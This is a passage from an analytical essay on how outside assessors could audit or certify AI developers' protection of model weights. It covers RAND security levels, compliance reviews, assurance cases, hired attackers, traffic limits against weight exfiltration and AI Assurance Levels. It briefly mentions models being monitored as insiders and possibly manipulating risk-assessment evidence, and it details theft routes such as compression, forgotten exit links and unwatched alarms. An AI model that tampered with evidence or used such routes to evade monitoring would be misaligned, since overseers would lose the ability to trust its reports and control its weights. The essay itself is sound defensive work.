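4. The attackers are no more capable than RAND's experts assumed.

With enough access, an assessor can establish the first and much of the second. The third is harder, partly because one forgotten copy of the weights can defeat an otherwise excellent system. The benchmark also covers only the attacks RAND knew about, and RAND assumes that others exist. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of were unknown to the public. The benchmark is therefore least reliable at SL4 and SL5, where the attackers are best at staying hidden.

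RAND recommends adding layers of defense against unknown attacks, but an assessor can count layers much more easily than show that they are independent. An attacker with a 30% chance of getting through each of eight independent layers has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of getting through them all. If there is also a 5% chance that a single flaw opens every layer, such as an administrator account that they all trust, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 20. Adding a ninth layer that trusts the same account would hardly reduce that chance.

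The fourth condition weakens as tools improve. RAND scored what attackers could do in 2024 and warned that some scores might change substantially. By May 2025, according to Thiergart, someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux. If AI makes such flaws easy to find, a criminal group can do what once took a larger and more skilled team, and defenses that meet a benchmark written for criminals in 2024 will no longer stop them.

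The definitions also leave room for dispute. RAND defines an SL3 system as one that can "likely thwart" its attackers, but gives no probability, and its scores concern a single operation. A system that stops 90% of attempts has about a 65% chance of being breached at least once in ten independent attempts. The wording for SL5 is even weaker. RAND asks only that someone could "plausibly" claim that the system would stop most top-priority operations, and competent assessors could easily disagree about what is plausible.

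RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called so small a number unnecessary or unworkable. They were also divided over limits on the rate of output, which the SL5 draft relies on heavily.

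A benchmark can show more reliably that an organisation falls short of a security level than that it meets one. RAND suggests using a benchmark to see whether an organisation consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given level. If a developer has no programme against insider threats and keeps copies of its weights on laptops, an assessor can confidently deny it SL3. The assessor still needs to take some care, because a developer may reach the same goal by different means.

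A certifier can avoid most of these difficulties by certifying something narrower. The certificate could state that an environment meets a named edition of the SL3 requirements, and leave the link between those requirements and real attackers to a published analysis that other experts can criticise. Such a certificate would still be useful, provided that nobody presents it as proof that the environment is safe from criminals. At SL3 the assessor can also test part of the link, since a developer can hire people with roughly the skills of a good criminal group and give one of them an employee's account. SL5 can't be tested this way because nobody can hire a thousand people with secret methods and a billion dollars, so a claim at that level has to rest almost entirely on argument and on whatever intelligence agencies know about attackers and are willing to share.

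### Whether anyone can reach SL5

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, ranks protecting weights from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses part of the problem with a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses one-way data links and mathematically verified protocols. In 2024, RAND was pessimistic about defending an internet-connected system with off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods. The new design uses neither, so the two reports are compatible.

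Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reached a similar view in a design exercise. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside", and they sketched a custom facility with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. If they are right, adding controls is a poor way to reach SL5, the highest level, and an assessor at that level should examine the design as a whole before turning to any list of controls.

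Such a facility would also be easier to assess than a research cluster, because its software hardly changes and few people enter it. A research cluster gets new code every day, and its staff need to experiment. The first credible SL5 certificate may therefore cover a building that only runs finished models, but not the cluster that trained them.

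## How an assessor proceeds without an agreed standard

Insurers, customers and governments want to know now how well AI developers protect their models, but the requirements for judging this are still drafts or are too vague for a developer to fail them. An assessor can start work anyway, but only with criteria, because a finding that a training cluster is "secure" means nothing until someone has written down what "secure" means for that cluster. If no standards body has done so, the developer, the assessor or the intended reader of the report must.

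Accountants often have to judge things for which no standard exists, and they have rules for doing so. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five tests that criteria must pass before an accountant bases an opinion on them. The criteria must be relevant, so that the conclusion helps the report's readers make a decision, and complete, omitting nothing that could change the conclusion. They must be reliable enough for similarly qualified assessors to reach reasonably consistent results. They must also be neutral, and clear enough that readers will not understand them in significantly different ways.

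Suppose a developer proposes the criterion "we delete old checkpoints promptly". It is relevant to anyone who fears theft, but it is incomplete because it leaves out copies held by a cloud host or an outside evaluator. It is also unreliable, because one assessor might accept a month as prompt and another only a day. If the developer defines "promptly" as 90 days because its software already deletes files on that schedule, the criterion isn't neutral either. A better version would require everyone who holds a checkpoint to delete it within seven days of a newer one passing its checks, unless a named manager records a reason for keeping it.

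To check quickly whether a law is too vague to serve as criteria, ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both comply with it. ETSI's phrase "proportionate protections" for model weights is too vague by this test. ICAEW also says that ISO/IEC 27001 is not suitable as criteria on its own and should first be turned into control objectives specific to the organisation.

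An accountant may normally presume that criteria from a recognised expert body are suitable if they are relevant to the readers' needs. The accountant needs to examine criteria written for a single job more closely. Under the American rules that the Journal of Accountancy described in 2001, an accountant who found such criteria unsuitable was supposed to decline the work.

Readers must also be able to see the criteria, but a developer may not want to publish the exact limit on its outbound traffic or the list of alarms its staff watch. ICAEW allows criteria that only specific readers can see, but this affects who can receive the report, so a developer can't keep its criteria secret and also advertise the opinion to the public.

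### Holding a developer to its own commitments

The most convenient criteria are often the commitments in the developer's own published safety policy. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, explain how an outsider could check whether a company follows its policy. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the policy and its implementation are good enough for the risks.

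The reviewer begins by fixing the version of the policy and listing every commitment in it. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to proceed from there. The reviewer can grade each commitment as the company wrote it, which takes little work but leaves much to interpretation. The reviewer can also rate processes on a five-level maturity scale, where the third level is typically a pass. The third method, which is closest to a security audit, is to translate each commitment into an objective and several controls. For example, if the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release, their sample controls include two designated monitors and a quarterly review of threats. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls and reports any departures from them.

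The final statement can say that a company complied with a named version of its policy during a stated period, apart from listed exceptions. But the policy may change during that period. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions issued between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a review of the company's conduct from March to August would involve all five. Anthropic also describes the aims in its safety roadmaps as public goals that it will grade itself on, rather than hard commitments, so a reviewer has to separate the two before looking for breaches.

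Some commitments are easy to turn into tests. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic listed limits on outbound bandwidth, rules for managing changes, controls on the software that staff devices may run, and two-party authorisation. An assessor can test two-party authorisation once someone specifies which actions need two people. In its current policy, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving these protections.

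Other commitments can be read in more than one way. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised a high degree of protection against most attackers in several groups, including "corporate espionage teams". The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* takes this to include such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and argues that Anthropic probably fell short. Another reader might take the phrase to mean ordinary industrial spies. A reviewer would have to choose between these readings before examining any controls, and the choice could determine the result of the review.

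The main weakness of this route is that a company can pass by promising little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores cover risk management in general and measure written commitments, so a developer's actual security could be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues also found that the policies qualified important actions with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which give a reviewer nothing definite to check.

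Assessors have few earlier results to learn from. Homewood and colleagues report that Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews, and that OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security controls. No results of compliance reviews at Anthropic or G42 appear to be public. Anthropic's policy now puts more weight on outside review of its risk reports, in which it explains why it considers the risks of its models acceptable. Someone reviewing these reports might never test an access control. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that an independent party must review a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic judges that it has significantly redacted the report. GovAI calls "highly capable" a very high bar.

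Homewood and colleagues' most modest option lets a company publish only the fact that a review took place, which tells outsiders almost nothing. A useful summary would at least list the commitments that the reviewer could not assess. That list would also show the company which commitments to rewrite.

### Adapting an existing catalogue

An assessor who doesn't want the developer to choose the criteria can adapt a public catalogue such as SP 800-53, as the Foundation for American Innovation advises. The developer and the assessor fill in the blanks in its controls, add what the baseline lacks, and record a substitute wherever a control doesn't fit.

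The record of a substitute matters more than any other document in this route. Suppose a control calls for software that inspects traffic between internal machines, which is impractical between accelerators during training. The record should state what the control was meant to achieve, in this case detecting an intruder who is moving data inside the network. It should also explain why the usual method fails, describe what replaces it, perhaps close monitoring of the checkpoint store and the management network, and list what remains uncovered. The assessor first decides whether the substitute achieves enough of the original aim, and only then tests whether it works, because a substitute that works perfectly may still be a poor replacement.

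To assess the controls, an assessor can use SP 800-53A, NIST's companion guide to the catalogue, whose current edition dates from January 2022. NIST describes its purpose as verifying that controls are in place, meet their objectives and achieve the desired results. *800-53a*, a set of online notes on the guide, summarises its three methods. Assessors examine documents, mechanisms or activities by reviewing or observing them, interview the people involved, and test something by operating it under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

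Examining documents, interviewing staff and testing systems often lead to different conclusions about the same control. For example, an AI developer may have a flawless written procedure requiring two people to approve any copying of a checkpoint. In an interview, an engineer may mention that her manager approves requests in batches without reading them. A test may show that the storage system accepts a second approval from the person who made the request. An assessor who only examined the procedure would miss both faults.

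Under the guide, the assessor also decides how thorough to be. NIST sets values for the depth and coverage of each method, and basic coverage means checking a representative sample. The report should give the level, because a finding from a few documents and one from hundreds of tests look the same in a summary. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5*, a vendor's paraphrase of the guide, explains that the assessor breaks each control into statements and judges each one "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". For the checkpoint rule, one statement might be that the system refuses a request with a single approval, and another that the two approvers are different people.

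The report can then state that on a given date the environment satisfied, say, 212 of the 220 controls in version 2 of a named list, and describe the eight exceptions. Readers can see what the assessor checked and argue about whether it was enough. They learn less about whether the controls work together. For example, a locked checkpoint store and a well-kept access list can both pass while a backup system copies every checkpoint to an open server. The Art of Service notes that the guide also covers whether a set of controls delivers the intended capability, and an assessor of an AI environment should assess this too.

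Tailoring is the weak point, because NIST deliberately made its procedures easy to customise, and a developer can drop a control it would fail and present a weak substitute as an improvement. Two developers could also satisfy every control on their own lists even if the lists had little in common. Someone other than the developer should therefore approve the list before testing begins. As NIST (2021) pointed out when it published the draft, its procedures can be used for self-assessments as well as independent ones, so citing SP 800-53A in a report doesn't show that an outsider did the work.

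### Judging an argument

When a design is so unusual that adapting a catalogue would mean replacing most of it, a developer can write an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular claim about its system is true. The type AI developers use most is the safety case, which Stelling and colleagues describe as an evidence-based argument that a system poses acceptable risk. A security case has the same structure, but its claim is about attackers.

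The developer starts with a precise claim, such as "no single employee can remove a usable copy of the weights", and divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it. One might be that the storage system never releases weights on one person's request, and another that no one person can change the system's rules. The developer attaches evidence to each smaller claim and lists its assumptions, for example that two employees don't conspire.

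The assessor then looks for ways the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. For example, a developer may say that no alarm went off in six months as evidence that nobody tried to copy the weights. The record would look the same if the alarm had been switched off during that time. Before accepting the record as evidence, the assessor should ask someone to set off the alarm deliberately and see who responds.

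Anthropic has moved its recommendations for the whole industry in this direction. It used to organise them around fixed AI Safety Levels, but in its current policy it asks developers for "a strong argument" about each kind of danger. For instance, if a model could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, its developer should argue that theft of the model's weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects this would probably require security close to RAND's SL4. It does not promise to follow these recommendations if its competitors don't.

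The advantage is flexibility, which matters when nobody can list the right measures in advance. The drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that parties may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, and a regulator that judges developers case by case could do so. The 2024 post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* had already noted the company's move towards safety cases in its rules on releasing models. It accepts the change because exact measures are hard to work out beforehand, but argues that the procedure for judging a case then becomes very important and calls for strong outside auditing.

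An assessor's statement on an assurance case should give the claim, the assumptions and a judgement on whether the evidence supports the claim under those assumptions. It shouldn't shorten this to "the system is secure". A long and well-written case can persuade an assessor who has thought only about the attack routes its author considered. One good precaution is to pay a separate team to write an opposing case that explains how the weights could be stolen.

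AI models now produce some of the evidence, which complicates the assessor's work. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including its own models. It also warns that once models do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, analysts must consider that a model may have manipulated the evidence. An assessor should record which evidence came from a model and check a sample of it without using that model.

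### Hiring attackers

An assessor can also have specialists try to break in. The environment passes if a defined attack fails or the defenders notice it in time. The developer and the assessor agree on the target, the starting point, the time and the permitted methods. They place a harmless decoy file beside the real weights, so that a successful test doesn't create another copy of the model. The assessor logs each attempt and afterwards compares the log with what the security team noticed.

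Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic expected its security audits to include broad, independent tests by highly regarded specialists, independent validation of the company's threat analysis, and a sampling audit of whether controls worked. The sampling audit complements the tests. Specialists are good at finding a forgotten server, but they have no reason to check whether staff removed everyone who left last year from every access list unless one of those accounts would help them break in.

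In the statement, the assessor can report what a particular team did, for instance that four testers with an ordinary researcher's account failed to remove the decoy in ten working days and that the security team noticed three of their five attempts. A single success would disprove the claim that nobody can remove the decoy, but a failure proves much less, since a better team might succeed.

The permitted methods also limit what readers can conclude when testers fail. Testers are rarely allowed to bribe an employee, burgle a supplier or tamper with a shipment of servers, though all three are among the attacks RAND considers. The report should list the methods the rules excluded, since readers may otherwise assume the testers tried everything. If the developer fixes a flaw and the testers then fail on a second attempt, the report should describe both attempts, because readers should know that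 the flaw existed.

### Reporting findings without an opinion

An accountant can also report without giving an opinion. Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) compares three services under American rules. In an examination, the accountant does enough work to obtain reasonable assurance and gives an opinion. A review involves less work and gives limited assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client agrees to a list of steps, and the accountant performs them and reports the findings without an opinion or conclusion.

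The article's example is a day care centre that advertises higher standards than the law requires, such as three carers for every eight small children instead of two for every ten. Parents and regulators ask for proof. The accountant can't examine or review the claim because the managers have no reasonable basis for making it. The centre settles for having the accountant carry out agreed procedures and issue a report that anyone may read, and it plans to improve its own checks so that it can have an examination later.

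Many AI developers may be in a similar position. A developer could believe that all its weights are behind a traffic limit without having checked every connection. American accountants can now also do a "direct examination", which CPA Academy describes as measuring something against suitable criteria without an assertion from management. This helps a developer that can't yet vouch for its own controls, but the accountant still needs the criteria.

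Under agreed procedures, the assessor reports factual findings. For example, the assessor might send a test file through each of 14 outbound connections and find that 13 stayed under the limit but a backup link ran forty times faster. The assessor might also list every account that can change the limit and find six, including one that belonged to somebody who had left in August. An insurer would learn more from those two findings than from most certificates.

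But the reader has to work out what the findings mean. Nobody has judged whether 14 was the right number of connections to test or whether the two procedures were enough, and a developer who wrote the list of procedures could have avoided every weak spot. This route suits readers with the expertise to write the procedures themselves, such as a large insurer or a defence ministry. It suits the public poorly, because a press release can truthfully reduce a list of findings to "independently assessed".

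### Weights that cannot leave unnoticed

Suppose a developer claims "our weights cannot leave unnoticed" and supports the claim with a limit on outbound traffic. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have stolen more than that, whatever method he used. Developers already use such limits. Anthropic has reported using them, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites the company as an example.

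For example, copying a two-terabyte model at a limit of one megabyte per second takes two million seconds, or about 23 days. This estimate assumes a single exit, an uncompressed file and a constant limit, so there could be less time to notice a theft.

| What the assessor discovers | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| One exit, and the limit holds | 23 days |
| Four exits, each with its own limit of 1 megabyte per second | 5.8 days |
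| One exit, but the thief compresses the weights to a quarter of their size | 5.8 days |
| Four exits and compressed weights | 35 hours |
| An administrator has raised the limit to 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours |
| A forgotten backup link runs at 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |

All these figures are illustrative. They show that the 23 days depend at least as much on the rest of the environment as on the limit.

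**Exit paths.** The assessor should list every path by which data could leave, starting from the cables and the cloud provider's records, because the developer's network diagram will omit any link the developer has forgotten. The list has to include the management network, backups, connections to evaluators and the interface that customers use. It also has to include people carrying data out of the building, since two terabytes fit on a portable drive. If nobody checks what people carry out, the developer should limit its security claim to theft through the network.

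The assessor needs to treat the customer interface separately, because the developer can't close it. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) studies a way to check a model's answers for hidden data, and concludes that such checks can narrow this channel but not remove it, since a server has to send responses. The checks might slow the theft of a whole model enough to matter, but small secrets could still get out. A traffic limit has the same weakness, because a 32-byte encryption key passes through almost instantly. If an outside backup company already has an encrypted copy of the weights, the key to it may be all the thief needs. The assessor therefore has to ask where the encrypted copies are and who holds their keys.

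A thief may accept a slightly worse model in exchange for a smaller file, so *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats compression as a serious threat. The developer should state the smallest version still worth stealing and calculate the copying time from its size. Compression can also help the defence. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text generally compresses better than weights, so a developer can compress the model's answers and set a tighter limit on outgoing data. Such a limit may not protect a small model at all, since a thief can copy 100 gigabytes in 28 hours at one megabyte per second. Thiergart and colleagues require other controls wherever a model isn't much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary.

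**Control of the limit.** If one administrator can raise the limit a hundredfold overnight, it won't stop her or anyone who steals her password. The assessor should find out whether the limit is in hardware or software, list everyone who can change or bypass it, and try to change it with a single account. A log of past changes is also useful, because engineers may have lifted the limit for an urgent transfer and forgotten to restore it.

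**The alarm.** A traffic limit only buys time, and somebody has to use that time. With several exits and compression, the assessor can write the time available as

T = S / (c × n × r)

where S is the size of the model, c the factor by which a thief can compress it, n the number of exits and r the limit on each. The claim holds only if the time to notice a theft plus the time to stop it is less than T. For four exits and fourfold compression, T is about 35 hours. A team that reads its alarms within 12 hours and needs four more to cut the connections would finish with 19 hours to spare. If nobody reads them from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning, which is 63 hours, a complete copy could leave over a weekend.

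A patient thief might stay well below the limit. If he used a tenth of it through one exit, he would need about 231 days to take an uncompressed copy, and no alarm based on speed would sound. A running total of outgoing data could still reveal him. If the environment normally sends out 30 gigabytes a day, he would add almost nine, a rise of nearly 30%. The assessor should ask whether anyone keeps that total and who is supposed to investigate when it rises.

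Each of the five routes would produce a different report about this claim.

| Route | What the assessor does | What the report may state |
|---|---|---|
| Own commitments | Finds the promise of a traffic limit in the policy and checks that the limit exists | The company kept this commitment from March to August |
| Adapted catalogue | Examines the settings, interviews the night shift and sends a test file through every exit found | The controls on boundaries, changes and alarms were satisfied, with one exception |
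| Assurance case | Checks the evidence for each term in the formula and for the response time | The evidence supports a minimum of 35 hours, assuming that no encrypted copy is held elsewhere |
| Hired attackers | Has testers try to move a 100-gigabyte decoy without anyone responding | This team failed in ten days, and staff noticed four of its five attempts |
| Agreed procedures | Performs the steps that the reader chose | One of 14 connections exceeded the limit |

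The decoy in the attack test is smaller than the model because testers could move only 864 gigabytes in ten days at one megabyte per second. With a full-sized, incompressible decoy, they would run out of time even if nobody was watching the alarm.

The report on the developer's commitments is the least informative, because a company can keep a promise to limit its traffic while a backup link stays open. The assurance case shows most clearly what the claim depends on. An assessor with enough time should probably start with it, use the catalogue's methods to check each term, and have the hired attackers test the least certain one, which will often be the number of exits.

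### Whether to wait for consensus

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered a quality mark for the methods that AI auditors use, but concluded that the market was not yet mature enough. Best practice and the standards based on it were still emerging, so certification might risk "inferring consensus where it does not exist". The roadmap also noted that certification is static, which makes it harder for firms to update their methods as practice improves.

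That discussion concerned auditors' methods, and the government left the certification of AI products out of it, but the same worry applies to AI environments. The disputes among RAND's experts showed that experts don't agree on what a training cluster needs, yet someone who sees a certificate for one will naturally assume that they do. An early certificate could also lock in weak practice, as a common minimum could.

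In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audits should begin before a standard is agreed. They want auditors to verify companies' claims about safety and security, and to evaluate companies' practices against their own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Auditors could also set their own criteria, and would state explicitly the assumptions behind each finding and the conditions under which it remains valid. Each report would include an AI Assurance Level, which indicates how much access and scrutiny the audit involved. Brundage and colleagues argue that the alternative, letting companies check their own work, has a poor record in other industries.

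The case for starting now is stronger, provided that the assessor limits the scope of the claim. ICAEW rules out giving limited assurance about a vague claim such as "the weights are appropriately protected". Criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough examination are also unsuitable for a lighter one, because doing less work doesn't make the claim any clearer. The assessor has to narrow the claim until it can be checked. A claim such as "Copying the model through the network would take at least 35 hours, and staff responded to test alarms within 16" doesn't imply a consensus about what AI developers in general should do, but it gives an insurer information that the insurer couldn't have found out alone.

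Waiting also hinders the people who write standards. They need to know which requirements assessors can test and where developers usually fail, and they can learn much of that only from assessments. Even if an assessor's published criteria later turn out to be poor, they give the next committee something to correct.

The British objection still has some force because many people will never see the narrowly worded conclusion. A developer's sales staff will be tempted to shorten it to "independently certified". The assessor's contract can require the developer to quote the conclusion in full or not at all, and allow the assessor to correct misquotations publicly.

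### When to call it a certificate

Agreed procedures don't produce a certificate in the strict sense, because the accountant draws no conclusion about whether anything meets the requirements. Hired attackers don't produce one either, because their report describes what one team managed to do. An opinion on an assurance case comes closer, but it concerns an argument for one system, and an assessor couldn't measure another developer against it.

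A favourable review of a developer's own policy could meet the literal definition of certification, since the policy contains requirements and the reviewer is independent. Calling it a certificate would still mislead people, because they expect someone other than the certificate holder to have written the requirements. "Compliance review" describes the work accurately without implying a stronger assurance.

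The remaining option is the adapted catalogue. Its result would deserve to be called a certificate if someone other than the developer had approved the list of controls before testing, everyone who relied on the result could read the list and the rules for failing, and the assessor could apply the same list to a second developer and reach a comparable verdict. One developer and one assessor can't arrange this by themselves, because a buyer, an insurer, an industry body or a regulator has to impose the same list on several companies. Until one does, the assessor should call the document an assessment report and put the criteria on its first page.

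## What the assessor must be allowed to see

How far a reader can trust an assessor's finding depends on what the developer let the assessor see. Two assessors could use the same list of controls and both report that an environment met it, even though one had only read the developer's policies and the other had tested the controls. The third premise, that evidence can show whether an environment meets the requirements, therefore depends partly on access. Developers have a good reason to limit access, because details of how they protect their model weights could help someone steal them.

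### What each kind of access can show

Suppose a developer claims that nobody takes a phone into the hall where it stores its weights. If the claim appears only in a public document, an outsider learns that the developer is willing to make it publicly. Where a false statement has legal consequences, that willingness is some evidence that the claim is true, but it is weak evidence.

Under a confidentiality agreement, the assessor can read the written rule, the training records and the log of confiscated phones, but the developer still chooses which documents to hand over. Much ordinary audit work involves little more than reading such documents. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers*, an auditor checks how a company corrects its faults mainly by reviewing the process and the paperwork, though the auditor should also confirm that somebody verified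 each fix after deployment.

In an interview, a technician might mention that night-shift staff bring phones in because they need them for login codes. She is more likely to say so if her manager isn't in the room and doesn't choose who gets interviewed.

With access to the live environment, the assessor can try to carry a phone through the door and see whether the guards stop them. This is direct evidence, but the guards may be unusually careful when they expect an assessor. An unannounced inspection mostly avoids this problem. If the night shift breaks the rule on one night in ten, a single surprise visit at night has a 10% chance of catching it, and twelve such visits have about a 72% chance.

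Evidence generally gets stronger in this order because the developer has less and less control over what the assessor sees, though one frank interview can reveal something that a week of testing would miss.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit justifies and what readers must still take on trust. Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes and negligence but will probably miss fraud. Audits at the two higher levels are meant to uncover deliberate deception as well.

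| Level | Length and access | Who audits | What the audit could uncover | What could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to versions of one system, selected documents, the company's written statements, some interviews | One organisation or a small team that discloses its conflicts of interest | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Any intentional concealment |
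| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inside of key systems, sampled logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Accredited auditors with stricter rules on independence | Negligence; practice that departs from policy; cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware |
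| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; logs that reveal tampering, checks on hardware, inspections at short notice | Independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks did not know |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels.

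In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable and called it the peak of current practice. Most outside evaluators at the time had no more access than an ordinary customer. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, though both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments starting soon.

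Assessors have since gained deeper access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October 2026 six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company signed agreements with four outside organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, tests whether models deceive their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

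The longer of these arrangements look more like AAL-2 than AAL-1 in length and access. But they mainly concern how models behave and whether the developer would notice bad behaviour, so none of them is an AAL-2 audit of how well a developer protects its weights.

Good access is also of limited use without enough people and time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports his argument, as three outside researchers had only six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose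 judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An audit report should therefore state the number of assessors and the days they had, as well as their level of access.

### One control at four levels

Much of the evidence at AAL-1 has little bearing on theft, because putting questions to a model to learn what it can do doesn't show who can copy its weights. To use the scale for security alone, an assessor has to replace those tests with evidence about storage, accounts and networks. The table makes this replacement for the rule that two people must approve every release of weights from storage.

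| Level | Evidence about the rule | What the assessor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The written procedure, a signed statement from management, a conversation with the head of security | The company says that it has this rule, and its documents agree |
| AAL-2 | A sample of 60 releases, interviews with engineers, an attempt to release a file with one approval | Two people approved every release in the sample, and the system refused the attempt |
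| AAL-3 | Several years of storage and network logs, with freedom to search any other system for copies | Every copy that the monitoring recorded had two approvals |
| AAL-4 | Logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, tests of the storage hardware, surprise visits by separate teams | The storage would not have released the weights on one approval, even if its administrators had tried to cheat |

The AAL-1 conclusion is almost useless to an insurer, who could have obtained the signed statement directly. AAL-2 is much more useful, but even if the assessor finds no exceptions among 60 randomly chosen releases, as many as 5% of all releases could have lacked a second approval, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample also misses copies made outside the approval system, and finding those is mostly a task for AAL-3. For ordinary security claims, AAL-2 seems to be the lowest level that can be called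 an "audit" without misleading people.

No AAL helps if two approvers conspire, because the rule permits what they do. An AAL measures how well someone has checked a claim, whereas RAND's security levels describe how strong an attacker the defences would stop. An assessor could establish at AAL-4 that a developer meets a weak requirement, or at AAL-2 that it meets most of a demanding one, so a report needs to state both the AAL and the security level.

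### Why deeper access can weaken security

Brundage and colleagues borrow a term from arms control, the transparency-security trade-off, for the problem that the information outsiders need is often the information a company most needs to protect. For security audits, the argument has four premises:

1. To verify a defence, an assessor has to learn how it works.
2. An assessor who knows this becomes a target.
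3. A report detailed enough for an expert to check also helps a thief.
4. A report without the detail gives readers nothing to check.

If all four are true, every gain in outsiders' confidence costs the developer some security.

An assessor must see the design of most controls, but not all, to verify that they work. Hired testers who haven't seen the design of an alarm can still establish that a decoy file did not get out. They learn less than an assessor who has seen the design, since they can't tell whether good design or luck stopped them.

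An assessor's notes can themselves be a security risk. They might record that a backup link has no traffic limit and that nobody reads its alarms at weekends, which a thief could otherwise spend months finding out. An assessor with five clients holds five such files, perhaps in an office less secure than any of the clients' own. Developers also worry that an assessor who moves between companies could take trade secrets to their rivals.

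The third depends on the detail and on timing. Describing an unlimited backup link is dangerous while the link is open and mostly harmless once the developer has closed it. Good defences should also still work when some details about them are public. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the keys. An AI environment can't fully meet that ideal, because guard rotas and alarm thresholds work partly because they are secret. But a developer who says that any description of its controls would help thieves is admitting that the controls are fragile.

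The fourth premise is too strong, because a reader who knows an assessor's record can learn something from a one-line conclusion. But few assessors have a record in AI security, so the premise is nearly true for now. Each of the usual remedies is meant to make one of the four premises false.

### Reading rooms and vetted assessors

A reading room keeps the evidence on the developer's premises, which makes an assessor a less valuable target. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tried this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted both on site and lent them devices that never left the building.

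This protects large secrets very well, because nobody can memorise two terabytes of weights, but an assessor can easily remember a small one, such as an alarm threshold. It also lets the developer see how the assessor works, because the escort knows which doors the assessor asks to open and a company laptop may record every search. Brundage and colleagues want secure rooms that also keep the company from observing or influencing the tests. For a security audit, a third party could supply and wipe the laptops, and the escort could stay out of interviews.

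Vetting tries to ensure that the people who learn the secrets won't sell them. Assessors can also divide the evidence, so that the one who studies the guards never sees the network. A bribed assessor can then reveal only part of the evidence. However, the worst flaws often come from how the parts connect. Someone has to see the evidence on both the guards and the network to notice that a guard's terminal connects to the management network. That person, usually the lead auditor, becomes the new target for bribery.

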